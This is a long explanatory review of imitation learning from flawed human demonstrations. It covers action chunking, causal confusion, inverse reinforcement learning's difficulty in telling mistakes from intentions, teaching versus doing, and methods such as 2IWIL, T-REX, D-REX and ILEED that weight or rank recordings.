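Outputting a chunk of actions together might help because it commits the agent to one plan. Suppose the script sets at the start whether the arm will grasp a block from the left or the right, and nothing in the early part of the movement shows which. A policy that outputs one action at a time has to pick a side at every step. If both sides are equally likely, the chance that 25 choices all agree is 2 × 0.5²⁵, or about one in 17 million. A policy that outputs 25 actions together has to choose only once. In practice, the arm's position soon shows which side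 it is heading for, so the problem is less extreme.

Park and Levine tested this explanation by making the script draw up a new plan at every step, so there was no hidden commitment to discover. The gap between the two kinds of policy narrowed but didn't close. A policy with chunks may also do better because it makes fewer choices and so has fewer chances to go wrong, but that can't be the whole explanation either. A policy that made a choice at every step, using an observation between zero and nine steps old, also did well, though not as well as the one with chunks.

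The scripts' mistakes alone cannot explain the failure, because the successful policies learned from demonstrations containing the same mistakes. Much of the difficulty of learning from human data may therefore come from skilled behaviour, in which people commit to one of several good plans without showing which.

Action chunking makes an agent less robust in one way, because the agent can't react if someone moves the block in the middle of a chunk. Even with chunking, a larger dataset isn't always better. In two tasks, policies trained on 30,000 or 50,000 demonstrations did slightly worse than policies trained on 10,000 from the same script. One unconfirmed explanation from Park and Levine is that a policy that has nearly memorised its data stays close to a recorded run, so it meets fewer unfamiliar situations.

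### When more information makes a clone worse

An alternative to chunking is to give the policy its recent history, from which it could infer the plan. When Park and Levine included the last 24 steps, the policies predicted the demonstrator's actions more accurately but could do worse at the task.

A possible reason is causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates it with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. In recordings, the light predicts braking very well, because a driver who is already braking usually continues. A clone can therefore learn to brake when the light is on and ignore pedestrians. On the road, the light stays off until the clone brakes, so the clone never starts braking.

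Past actions provide the same kind of clue. If a demonstrator repeats the previous action in 98 per cent of steps, a policy that always repeats the previous action will be right 98 per cent of the time on the recordings but will never begin the task. Flawless demonstrations don't prevent this, because a smooth expert is at least as predictable as a clumsy one.

de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the input in several control tasks and video games, using demonstrations made by programs. The clones then needed many more demonstrations to do equally well, or never managed it. In the game Pong, the clone with the extra information predicted unseen recordings better but scored lower when it played. They also cite driving experiments by other researchers in which a policy that saw the car's past positions averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for one that didn't, although both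 figures varied widely.

This seems to conflict with robomimic, where memory helped a great deal. However, Mandlekar and colleagues found that giving the policy information about the arm's speed and joints lowered its success rate by 49 to 88 per cent in relative terms when it learned from exact object positions. They suspected overfitting. Causal confusion could also explain the drop, because the arm's speed reveals what the operator has just done. It is still unclear when memory will help or hurt, and accuracy on recorded data doesn't reliably predict which will happen.

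Asking an expert can show which inputs matter. De Haan and colleagues train one network that can ignore any chosen subset of its inputs, so each subset gives a different policy. They look for situations where these policies disagree most, ask the expert what to do there, and favour the policies that agree with the answers. The method needed far fewer questions than DAgger. If no expert is available, they run the policies and compare their rewards.

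A set of *n* inputs has 2ⁿ subsets, too many to try one by one when the inputs are image features. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) builds the search for relevant inputs into ACT, a policy that uses action chunks. In new environments, the resulting policy generalised better than the original ACT and better than training with randomised scenes. Its success rate was only 0.02 when it received all its inputs, but this overstates the harm from irrelevant inputs because the policy had little training in that condition.

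### Language-model agents that learn from their own attempts

Language-model agents that operate websites or other software have the same gap in their training data. An expert who books a train ticket correctly never sees the error page for a missing date, so an agent trained to imitate the expert has no example of how to leave that page.

*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) proposes to fill the gap by training on the agent's own actions and their results, without any reward. In the first of its two methods, implicit world modelling, the agent learns to predict the state that follows its action. If it submits the form without a date, it learns to predict the error page. The bad action appears only in the input, so training doesn't encourage the agent to repeat it, whereas cloning a failed attempt would. The agent still needs good examples or some other guide to learn which action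 to take.

The second method, self-reflection, makes more direct use of failures. The agent writes an explanation of why its action was poor, given what happened next, and then trains on that explanation. In the booking example, it might note that the form requires a date and that it should fill in the calendar first. The agent supplies the kind of correction that an expert provides in DAgger, which saves the expert's time but leaves nobody to catch a wrong explanation.

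*Agent Learning via Early Experience* cites earlier studies which found that asking a model to reconsider its answer, without further training, often fails if the model gets no outside feedback. The TEACh agent with the error-recovery procedure had such feedback because the simulator reported failed steps. Training on observed consequences gives the agent similar information, but only about errors with visible effects. If a customer asks for a ticket "next Friday" and the agent picks the wrong week, the website still accepts the booking. Only the customer can tell the agent that it misunderstood, so practising on the website alone won't teach it to ask which Friday the customer meant.

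## Can a learner tell a person's mistake from a person's intention?

A learner can tell a mistake from an intention only if it starts with some assumption about how people make mistakes. Without one, any amount of recorded behaviour fits several contradictory accounts of what a person wanted. Reasonable assumptions have worked well in small experiments, but slightly wrong ones can in theory lead to badly wrong conclusions. People's remarks while they act can often quickly show whether they made a mistake, provided they mostly mean what they say.

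Behaviour cloning only predicts actions, so it doesn't have to tell mistakes from intentions. That distinction matters when an agent has to help someone. TEACh's coffee tasks, for example, often required the agent to leave the machine on or off as the person had, whether or not the person meant to.

### Working backwards from behaviour to goals

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy that earns a high total reward, given a reward function that scores each action in each situation. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from behaviour. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) distinguishes between using it to imitate a person and using it to learn what the person is trying to achieve. Only the second use requires the inferred reward to match the person's real motives, so engineers with that aim have to account for the person's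 mistakes. An agent that knows the goal can also do better than the person, and can still pursue the goal if its surroundings change.

To infer a goal, the learner needs a model of how goals lead to actions. The simplest model assumes that people act optimally, so everything they do is intentional. A common alternative is the Boltzmann model:

P(*a*|*s*) ∝ exp(β*Q*(*s*, *a*)).

*Q*(*s*, *a*) is the value to the person of taking action *a* in situation *s*, including the value of what the action makes possible later. β measures how reliably the person chooses actions of higher value. If two actions differ in value by 1, the person picks the better one 50 per cent of the time at β = 0, 73 per cent at β = 1 and 95 per cent at β = 3. Under this model, people make mistakes, but serious ones are rare.

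Mistakes can therefore be informative. Suppose that people holding a dirty mug put it in the sink 90 per cent of the time, pick up a saltshaker 9 per cent of the time and drop the mug 1 per cent of the time. At β = 1, picking up the saltshaker is worth log(90/9) = 2.3 less than using the sink, and dropping the mug is worth log(90/1) = 4.5 less. A planner would never do either, so a learner could not tell from its demonstrations which is worse.

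Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, state the general result that a learner can recover how a person's goal ranks every possible policy if the Boltzmann model is correct, whereas optimal behaviour usually does not determine the whole ranking. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, cite work by Chan, Critch and Dragan in which a learner that knew a person's type of irrationality could infer the reward better from that person than from an optimal expert. Imperfect behaviour can therefore be better data than a perfect demonstration for learning what people want, but only if the learner has the right model of the imperfections.

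### A coffee machine left on

Suppose someone makes coffee and walks away with the machine still on. They may have wanted it on, perhaps for a second cup, they may not have cared, or they may have wanted it off and forgotten. Someone who wanted it off and remembered would have switched it off. To work out how likely each explanation is, the learner multiplies its prior probability by the chance that such a person would leave the machine on, then rescales the results to sum to one.

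| Explanation | Prior | Chance of leaving it on | Product | Updated probability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted it on | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.095 | 13.7 |
| Didn't care | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.300 | 43.2 |
| Wanted it off but forgot | 0.3 | 1 | 0.300 | 43.2 |

A learner that excludes mistakes uses only the first two rows, so it gives "wanted it on" a probability of 0.095/0.395, or 24 per cent. The difference between 14 and 24 per cent can change what a helpful robot should do. If wrongly switching the machine off is as bad as wrongly leaving it on, the first learner should switch it off, because the person is three times as likely to want it off as on. The second learner gives zero probability to the person wanting it off, so it never has a reason to touch the switch.

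More data can make this worse. Suppose a forgetful person faces the same situation five days in a row and forgets every time. The learner that rules out mistakes puts the probability that the person wanted it on at 80 per cent, while the learner that allows for forgetting puts it at 20 per cent. The Boltzmann model has a similar weakness because it treats errors as random, so a repeated error looks like a preference.

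### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the question

The coffee example needed a prior for forgetfulness. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that such a prior cannot come from behaviour alone. They describe a person as a reward function combined with a decision process, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The learner observes only the behaviour.

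To make the problem as easy as possible, they let the learner know exactly what the person would do in every situation. Several descriptions still fit the person making coffee:

- They want coffee, choose sensibly most of the time and sometimes forget the switch.
- They want to avoid coffee and consistently choose the worst actions for that goal.
- They want to perform exactly the actions they perform, including leaving the machine on, and never make a mistake.
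- They want nothing and act out of fixed habit.

Every reward function fits the observed behaviour, because it can be paired with a decision process that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour. If a decision process *p* turns the reward *R* into the observed behaviour, the anti-rational description pairs −*R* with −*p*, the process that reverses the sign of any reward it receives and then does what *p* would do. The two sign reversals cancel, so the behaviour is the same.

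Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the decision process, and argue that this doesn't help:

1. Any description that fits can be turned into the person's behaviour by one short extra instruction. No description can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself.
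2. The absurd descriptions come close to that minimum. One of them gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, then adds the rule "take the action with the highest reward".
3. The anti-rational description is about as short as the sensible one, since it only adds the two changes of sign.
4. The sensible description has to specify which mistakes people make and how large they are. For example, an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay for something, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

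The argument depends on the programming language, because someone could design one in which the sensible description is the shortest. The fourth step is also a conjecture supported by examples. But even if the sensible description were as short as the absurd ones, a learner still couldn't use simplicity to tell a goal from its opposite.

The choice doesn't matter for predicting behaviour. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a later post about this result, compares it to a choice between two physical theories that make identical predictions. The choice matters when an agent acts on the inferred goal, because the agent would bring the person coffee under one description and hide it under another. Armstrong and Mindermann show that, whatever policy the agent follows, its loss is at least half the worst possible under some reward function consistent with the behaviour.

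### Assumptions and evidence that break the tie

People often agree about which of someone's actions are mistakes, even though the impossibility result applies to them too. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which go beyond simplicity and are not learned from observation. The coffee example contains several of these assumptions. For instance, its table has no row for a person who hates coffee and keeps failing to avoid it.

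Assumptions about what counts as a mistake vary between people and over time. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by Slovic and Tversky in which participants disagreed about the rational choice in a gambling problem, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A learner that adopts one person's idea of a mistake may therefore misjudge someone else.

Hong and colleagues report that Rohin Shah and others also tried to learn the biases, using demonstrations from several similar tasks, but concluded that this was difficult without prior knowledge. That is roughly what one would expect from the impossibility result.

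A learner could also look beyond actions. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a very strong poker hand, and only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob win, but he is playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet, which ends the hand. She could make the same call for either of two reasons. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win and think, based on his confidence, that he will.

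If Alice were a computer program, an engineer could read the code and see whether she calls when her estimated chance of winning is above or below a half. This works only if the variables mean what their names suggest, and a human brain has no labelled variables. We could also watch Alice play when she knows Bob's hand, but interpreting that behaviour would again require assumptions about her rationality.

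### How wrong can the assumptions be?

No model of human error will be exactly right, so it matters how quickly the learner's conclusions get worse as the model becomes less accurate. Skalse and Abate proved that if the learner assumes perfect behaviour, any deviation from it can lead to wrong conclusions. If the learner assumes the Boltzmann model instead, it still infers a reward with the right optimal actions as long as the person takes every action at least occasionally and the best action most often. β can be wrong, and the errors don't have to follow the exponential formula.

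This condition resembles the one for a clone that always takes the most likely action, which requires people to choose the right action more often than any other. Both conditions fail when most people make the same mistake, and the learner then takes that mistake for their goal.

Both models can infer the wrong intention if they make a wrong assumption about what people believe their actions will do. Someone may leave the coffee machine on because they think it switches itself off. A learner that assumes they understand the machine will count this as evidence that they forgot to turn it off or wanted it on, when neither is true.

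The models are just as sensitive to the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that describes how much people care about later rewards. A reward *t* steps away counts for γ*ᵗ* of its full value. To see the problem, take any function Φ of the situation and add

γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

to the reward for every move from *s* to *s*′. Over a whole run, these additions cancel except for a constant that depends on the starting situation. They don't change behaviour, so the learner cannot rule them out. But if the person's real discount factor is γ′, a remainder of (γ − γ′)Φ(*s*′) is left at each step. Φ can be as large as one likes, so the remainder can outweigh the real reward even if γ and γ′ are almost equal.

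Skalse and Abate measure the resulting error as a distance between two reward functions, from 0 if they rank all policies the same way to 1 if their rankings are opposite. If the discount factor is even slightly wrong, the learner cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5, so the two reward functions may be almost unrelated.

Small errors in the recorded behaviour are no safer. Under the Boltzmann model, someone who leaves the machine on 50.1 per cent of the time prefers it on, but a recording error of 0.2 percentage points would lower the figure to 49.9 and lead the learner to conclude that they prefer it off. This mistake could matter a great deal to the person, even though their choices are split almost evenly. The model's predictions depend only on β multiplied by *Q*, so a strong preference in an unreliable person looks the same as a weak preference in a reliable one.

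Hong and colleagues are more optimistic. They also prove a bad worst case, but it requires a person whose biases affect exactly the actions that happen to be in the recording. Under a smoothness condition, they show that

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/*c*) × average mismatch.

The mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real behaviour and the assumed model. The constant *c* describes how sharply the probability of the recorded actions falls as the reward moves away from the best fit. Roughly, the condition requires that someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla never switches to vanilla because chocolate becomes more rewarding. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates this condition.

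In the simulations, an agent could stop at a safe point worth 1 or take a longer path past lava to a more valuable goal, and its moves went astray 30 per cent of the time. Some simulated people underestimated this risk and others cared too little about the future. The error in the inferred value of the goal grew gradually with the size of the bias.

Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing a game where the player lands a spacecraft on a pad, and the learner had to infer where the pad was. The players did not allow properly for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so a learner that assumed they were expert pilots would misjudge the pad's position. When the researchers made the learner's assumed model of the players more like a behaviour clone of them, the inferred position became more accurate.

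Skalse and Abate object that this analysis measures error by the distance between the numbers that define the two rewards, which can be tiny even for opposite goals. They also object to the assumption that only one reward function fits the data best. Hong and colleagues accept both as limitations. Each of their experiments also had only one unknown number, either the value of the goal or the position of the pad. The learner already knew that people would rather land than crash, so it never faced Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. The two sets of results are compatible, because a roughly correct model of human error may be enough when the learner knows what kind of thing people want, but there is no general guarantee when it doesn't.

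A learner can also be wrong about which options the person had. If the person couldn't reach the switch, they didn't choose to leave the machine on. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that these errors range from harmless to severe, depending on which options the learner wrongly includes or leaves out.

### Learning people's habits from known goals

A learner can train on the behavior of people whose goals are known, instead of assuming a formula for human error. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) trains a separate imitation policy for each possible goal. Given the start of a new run, the learner picks the goal whose policy best matches the actions so far.

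One example is a person who always walks to the grocery shop through a park to the north, although a route that starts to the east is just as short. One morning the person sets off east. A learner that assumes people only take shortest routes rates the shop and the person's workplace as equally likely destinations, but a learner that knows the habit correctly infers the workplace.

In a simulated grid where agents followed fixed preferences of this kind, all versions of GRAIL were nearly perfect. A method based on reward-maximising behaviour had an F₁ score of only 0.3 to 0.5 (F₁ is a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1). When the demonstrations contained pointless turns before each move, similar to the no-ops in TEACh, GRAIL's advantage was about 0.1 to 0.3.

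The demonstrations came from scripts and trained programs, and each was labelled with its goal. Those labels supply information that behaviour alone doesn't provide, so GRAIL does not contradict the impossibility result. GRAIL also doesn't determine whether a habit is a mistake. Elhadad and colleagues call the walk through the park a bias, but the person may simply like the park. The difference doesn't affect predictions of the destination, but it would matter if a robot were choosing the person's route.

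In another model, people stop trying once the result is good enough, an idea that goes back to Herbert Simon's theory of "satisficing". *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a beginner who lands a simulated spacecraft slowly and jerkily but is content not to have crashed. The agent is trained to beat each demonstration on every listed measure, such as distance from the landing pad and speed of rotation. If it succeeds, the demonstrator should accept the result however they weigh those measures, so the method doesn't require determining whether the jerkiness was intentional.

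This also relies on a normative assumption, because somebody has to list the costs and know that less of each is better. If the list for making coffee includes electricity but not the wish for a second cup, the agent will switch the machine off even when someone wanted it left on.

### Doing a task and teaching it

People may behave differently when they know a learner is watching than when they are acting only to get something done. Ho, Littman and colleagues found in *Showing versus Doing* (2016) that people systematically change their behaviour when teaching, and that even standard inverse reinforcement learning benefits from the change.

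Milli and Dragan used data from one of their experiments in a later study, *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019). Sixty participants moved through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. Each of three tile colours was either safe or lost the participant 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that another person would watch their demonstration, and also earned the points that person later scored. These teachers were more likely to visit several safe colours and to loop repeatedly over safe tiles.

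A learner that expects efficient behaviour would treat the loops as mistakes, although their purpose was to show that the tiles were safe. Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue that pauses, repetition and exaggeration can also carry meaning when both sides know that a demonstration is meant to communicate. The no-ops in TEACh are unlikely to be such signals, because the Follower was carrying out a task, not teaching it.

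An efficient demonstration can leave out what the learner most needs to know. In another example from Milli and Dragan, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a person who is just going somewhere takes either route equally often, but a teacher always takes the grass, because walking on the pavement would not show the robot that grass is allowed.

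In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described this situation as a game called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. As Milli and Dragan explain it, the person and the robot share a reward, but only the person knows what it is. The person therefore benefits from actions that inform the robot, even if they are not the most efficient way to do the task.

The robot also has to know whether it is watching a teacher. Suppose it starts out thinking that grass is as likely to be allowed as forbidden, and then sees someone walk on the pavement. If it takes the person to be simply going somewhere, the probability that grass is forbidden rises to

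0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2/3.

The second robot assumes the person is teaching, so it assigns a probability of 1 that the person could not use the grass, since a teacher would have used it if they could. If the person was not teaching, this robot is certain of something it has little evidence for, while the first robot, which does not assume teaching, still has reason to ask.

Milli and Dragan prove that assuming someone is teaching when they are not is never better, for any shared goal, than the opposite mistake. Let *U*(person, robot) be the shared score, and call a robot "literal" if it expects ordinary behaviour and "pedagogic" if it expects teaching. Then

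*U*(teacher, literal) ≥ *U*(doer, literal) ≥ *U*(doer, pedagogic).

The left-hand inequality holds because teachers choose actions that work at least as well with a literal robot as ordinary behaviour does. The right-hand inequality holds because the literal robot is the best response to someone who is only doing the task.

With the recorded teachers, the pedagogic robot did slightly worse than the literal robot, although in theory it should be the best match for a real teacher. The difference was not statistically significant. Milli and Dragan found some evidence that the pedagogic robot did worse because people differ in how much they teach, but having the robot estimate this for each person had no effect.

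They also found that a model can predict people's actions better and still lead to worse conclusions about their goals. Both this result and that of the spacecraft experiment, where a better model led to better inference, are consistent with Hong and colleagues' formula. The formula only limits how large the error can be, and an error can grow while it stays below a falling limit.

### What people's words add

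Suppose the person who left the coffee machine on comes back, looks at it and says "oops". Say that someone who had forgotten would do this 40 per cent of the time, someone who didn't care 2 per cent of the time and someone who wanted it on 1 per cent of the time. Multiplying the earlier products by these chances gives

- wanted it on: 0.095 × 0.01 = 0.00095, or 0.7 per cent of the total
- didn't care: 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006, or 4.7 per cent
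- forgot: 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, or 94.5 per cent.

The word "oops" raises the probability of a mistake from 43 to about 95 per cent. The learner that excludes mistakes cannot use the word properly, and instead raises its probability that the person didn't care from 76 to 86 per cent.

If the person comes back and says nothing, the probability that they forgot falls to 32 per cent. Silence is evidence only when the person could have spoken and the recording would have included their words, so a silent video or a planner's list of movements provides no such evidence.

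A correction such as "no, the other mug" shows that the last action was not what the person wanted. A reason such as "leave it on, Sam wants a cup" supports an explanation that seemed unlikely from the action alone. A question such as "should this be off?" shows that the speaker doesn't know, so their next action may be a guess that reveals little about what they prefer.

The impossibility result also applies to speech, because talking is behaviour too. An anti-rational person could say "oops" whenever things went to plan, so the learner still has to assume that people usually mean what they say. It also has to work out what the remark refers to, since "oops" might be about a dropped spoon.

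Several of the agents built for TEACh infer goals from language. But Gella and colleagues' model, given only the dialogue, missed most of what Followers did, and DANLI was more accurate when it also had a record of the person's earlier actions. Words and actions evidently contain different information, so a learner does better with both. Neither experiment tested whether the learner could recognise a mistake.

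*Show or Tell?* reports a related difference from a cooperative teaching game in which teacher and learner did not always perceive the same things. This mismatch hurt teaching through language more than teaching by demonstration, but demonstrations were less likely to convey nuanced information. For example, the phrase "the mug by the kettle" doesn't help a robot that can't see the kettle, but a demonstration alone is unlikely to explain that the machine should stay on only when guests are coming.

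People also make mistakes in what they say, as some of TEACh's Commanders did. A robot that can talk could ask "Did you mean to leave this on?", which would often take less work than collecting more recordings. But the answer does not always settle what the person intended. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's reports of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

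## How can imperfect human demonstrations be used without copying their faults?

An agent can learn from flawed demonstrations without copying most of their faults if it has some way to judge which actions to trust. It can use quality scores, rankings, the demonstrators' identities, rewards or written criticism. Without any of these, it has to rely on assumptions about what mistakes look like. These methods have beaten ordinary cloning in some experiments, but they can also make a clone worse if the scores or assumptions are wrong. Selecting for quality may also remove the questions, searching and unusual users that made human recordings worth collecting, and few experiments measure this loss.

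### Weighting the recordings

Many of the methods keep the formula for behaviour cloning but multiply each recorded pair by a weight *w*ᵢ. Training then looks for the policy that maximises

Σᵢ *w*ᵢ log π_θ(*a*ᵢ | *s*ᵢ).

Ordinary cloning sets every weight to 1. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (Sagheb and Losey, 2025) points out that several later methods use this formula with different rules for setting the weight.

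Suppose 100 recordings contain the same step, with one right action and one wrong one. Careless people made 70 of the recordings and err 70 per cent of the time, which gives 49 errors. Careful people made the other 30 and err 10 per cent of the time, which gives 3. The wrong action therefore appears in 52 per cent of the recordings, and a clone that takes the most likely action always gets this step wrong. If the careless recordings count half, the wrong action's share falls to

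(0.5 × 49 + 3) / (0.5 × 70 + 30) = 27.5/65, or 42 per cent.

The same clone now always gets the step right. A clone that samples its actions gains much less, since it still errs 42 per cent of the time. Any weight below about 0.86 for the careless recordings would have given the right action a majority, so the weights can be rough as long as they favour the careful demonstrators.

If the careful recordings count half instead, the wrong action's share rises to

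(49 + 0.5 × 3) / (70 + 0.5 × 30) = 50.5/85, or 59 per cent.

This could easily happen if engineers took speed as a sign of skill and the careless people were fast.

Weighting also reduces the amount of usable data. The effective number of recordings, commonly approximated as (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*², is 89 when the 70 careless recordings get half weight and 30 when they are discarded.

### Scoring some of the actions

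Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, take their weights from confidence scores. The score *r*(*s*, *a*) is the probability that a recorded pair came from an optimal policy and not from one of the worse policies in the mixture. If *p*(*s*, *a*) is the pair's share of the recordings and α is the share of all pairs that came from the optimal policy, Bayes' rule gives

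*p*_optimal(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) *p*(*s*, *a*) / α.

In the earlier example, people with a dirty mug chose the sink 90 per cent of the time and the saltshaker 10 per cent. If raters score these actions 0.8 and 0.1, then α = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. The saltshaker's share falls from 10 per cent to 0.1 × 0.1/0.73, or 1.4 per cent.

Scores can be cheaper to collect than good demonstrations because a basketball fan can recognise good play without being able to play well. The raters also need to score only some of the data. The first of Wu and colleagues' two methods, 2IWIL, works as follows:

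1. Raters score a small share of the recorded pairs, and the average score serves as the estimate of α.
2. A classifier learns from the scored and unscored pairs to predict the missing scores.
3. The agent practises the task while another network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrations. Each demonstrated pair counts in proportion to *r*/α.
4. The agent earns a reward for behaviour that the discriminator cannot tell from the weighted demonstrations, and steps 3 and 4 repeat.

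The second method, IC-GAIL, corrects the comparison for the share of bad behaviour in the mixture instead of using a classifier. It learned more slowly than 2IWIL but performed better in the end. Wu and colleagues report that scoring a small portion of the demonstrations significantly improved imitation.

The main weakness is that raters may apply different standards. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality*, observe that a cautious person may give the same demonstration a lower score than an optimistic person would. If one cautious rater halves every score, α also halves and the weights stay the same. But if a harsh rater scores the careful demonstrators and a lenient rater scores the careless ones, the careless demonstrations can end up with more weight than the careful ones.

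Many datasets have no scores. In a later comparison of methods, *Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations* (2023) replaced the missing scores with each demonstrator's normalised reward. This gives all of a demonstrator's actions the same score, so it cannot separate a skilled demonstrator's mistakes from their good actions.

Zhang and colleagues avoid the need for scores by learning a weight for every recorded pair. They need only a few demonstrations that someone has ranked from best to worst. Training repeats four steps:

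1. Take a trial training step with the current weights.
2. Check how well the resulting model agrees with the ranking.
3. Change the weights in the direction that would have improved this agreement.
4. Take the training step again with the new weights.

If copying the saltshaker detours makes the model rate a bad session above a good one, the method gives those detours less weight. In simulations and on a real robot, it achieved higher rewards than other imitation methods, and it could learn a successful policy even without optimal demonstrations.

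Zhang and colleagues also prove that the weights converge if training steps that improve imitation also improve agreement with the ranking. The proof bounds the slope of the ranking loss, so it guarantees weights that no small change would improve, but they may not be the best ones. With only a few ranked demonstrations, a policy could agree with the ranking and still do badly elsewhere.

### Learning a reward from a ranking

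A ranking can also show what would be better than any of the demonstrations. T-REX, which Brown, Goo and colleagues introduced in 2019, learns a reward function from ranked demonstrations and then trains an agent to maximise it by trial and error. Let *R*(A) and *R*(B) be the total rewards that the function gives to two demonstrations. If people ranked B above A, the loss for that pair is

−log [*e*^*R*(B) / (*e*^*R*(A) + *e*^*R*(B))].

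The fraction is the probability that B is better, and it has the same form as the Boltzmann model of human choice. The loss is 0.31 if B's total is 1 higher than A's and 0.05 if it is 3 higher. Training adjusts the function to minimize the summed loss over all ranked pairs.

Suppose three people make coffee in 90, 70 and 55 actions, and a rater prefers the shorter sessions. A function that subtracts points for each action fits this ranking, and it would score a 40-action session above all three. An agent that maximises this function can therefore do better than the best person it learned from. It would not learn to do this from weighting the demonstrations alone.

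The extrapolation can also go wrong. If the faster people spent less time rinsing the mug, a function that penalises rinsing fits the ranking equally well, and the agent may learn to serve coffee in a dirty mug. Zhang and colleagues warn that a reward learned from a few rankings may not carry over to unfamiliar situations. An agent that practises to maximise the reward is likely to reach such situations.

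D-REX, a later method from the same group, produces the rankings without human ratings. It trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations, runs that policy with increasing amounts of random noise in its actions, and ranks the runs with less noise higher. T-REX then learns a reward from this ranking.

D-REX relies on noise making behaviour worse. Zhang and colleagues object that noise may not do so if the original demonstrations were random or malicious. The method can also fail when an ordinary clone gets stuck. For example, a clone that keeps putting a mug down and picking it up again may escape the loop only when noise changes its action. D-REX would then rank the stuck run above the successful one.

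### Estimating each person's skill

Datasets often record who gave each demonstration. ILEED, the method that Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022) propose in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, uses this information to estimate people's skill without scores or rankings. If the agent chooses from a list of |A| actions, the model of a person with skill ρ is

π_person(*a*|*s*) = ρ π\*(*a*|*s*) + (1 − ρ)/|A|.

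One method assumes that each demonstrator follows the best policy, π\*, with probability ρ, their skill level, and otherwise picks an action at random. It estimates the policy and everyone's skill levels together by maximizing the probability of the recorded actions. For continuous actions, it models lower skill as a wider spread around the best policy's actions.

In the weighting example, suppose one person gave all 70 careless recordings and another gave the 30 careful ones. If π\* chooses the right action, a skill of 0.8 fits the careful person exactly, because 0.8 + 0.2/2 = 0.9. The careless person does worse than chance, so the closest fit is a skill of 0. If π\* chooses the wrong action, the best fit gives the careless person a skill of 0.4 and the careful person a skill of 0. The recorded actions are about 200 times as probable under the first explanation, so ILEED would choose the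 right action even though most recordings show the wrong one.

ILEED succeeds here because the careful person is more consistent. If the careless person had made the same error 80 per cent of the time, the second explanation would have fitted better and ILEED would have learned the error. ILEED can also mistake deliberate variety for a lack of skill. Beliaev and colleagues acknowledge that the best policy can be hard to tell from a less skilled version of a different policy. For example, a cook who alternates between two equally good ways of making coffee could look like a less skilled version of a cook who always uses one of them.

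In one simulated test, ten demonstrators moved through a grid with obstacles, but only one of them was competent. Ordinary cloning earned an average reward of 0.18 out of 1, and ILEED earned 0.91. When all ten were competent, cloning still earned only 0.63, while ILEED earned 0.94. Much of ILEED's advantage must therefore have come from something other than finding the one competent demonstrator.

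Beliaev and colleagues also tested ILEED on the robomimic recordings of six people fitting a nut onto a rod. The table gives success rates for ILEED, for the clone with memory, and for IRIS, a method that also learns from rewards.

| Demonstrators | Demonstrations | Clone with memory (%) | ILEED (%) | IRIS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two inexperienced | 100 | 39.3 | 46.7 | 38.7 |
| Two adequate | 100 | 45.3 | 53.3 | 42.0 |
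| Two experienced | 100 | 66.0 | 72.7 | 60.0 |
| Inexperienced and adequate | 200 | 55.3 | 59.3 | 43.3 |
| Inexperienced and experienced | 200 | 73.3 | 77.3 | 56.7 |
| Adequate and experienced | 200 | 74.0 | 77.3 | 56.7 |
| All six | 300 | 78.0 | 78.0 | 52.7 |

ILEED outscored behavioral cloning by about 7 or 8 points when the demonstrations came from two people of similar skill, by about 4 points when they came from people at two skill levels, and not at all when they came from all six people. If ILEED helped by separating skilled people from unskilled ones, its gains should have been larger in the mixed groups. Those groups also provided more demonstrations, so ILEED may mainly help when data are scarce. Each ILEED figure averages only three training runs.

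ILEED's estimates of skill are more convincing. Beliaev and colleagues divided online chess players into five groups by rating and gave ILEED their moves from endgames with only kings and pawns. The estimated skill rose with rating across all five groups, from 0.9207 for the lowest to 0.9329 for the highest, although the top two were almost equal.

ILEED can also estimate each person's skill separately for each situation. It learns one set of numbers for the abilities a situation requires and another for how good each person is at them. A person might count as an expert at washing mugs but a beginner at finding them. Beliaev and colleagues found that this didn't help in the experiments above, so they used a single skill level per person.

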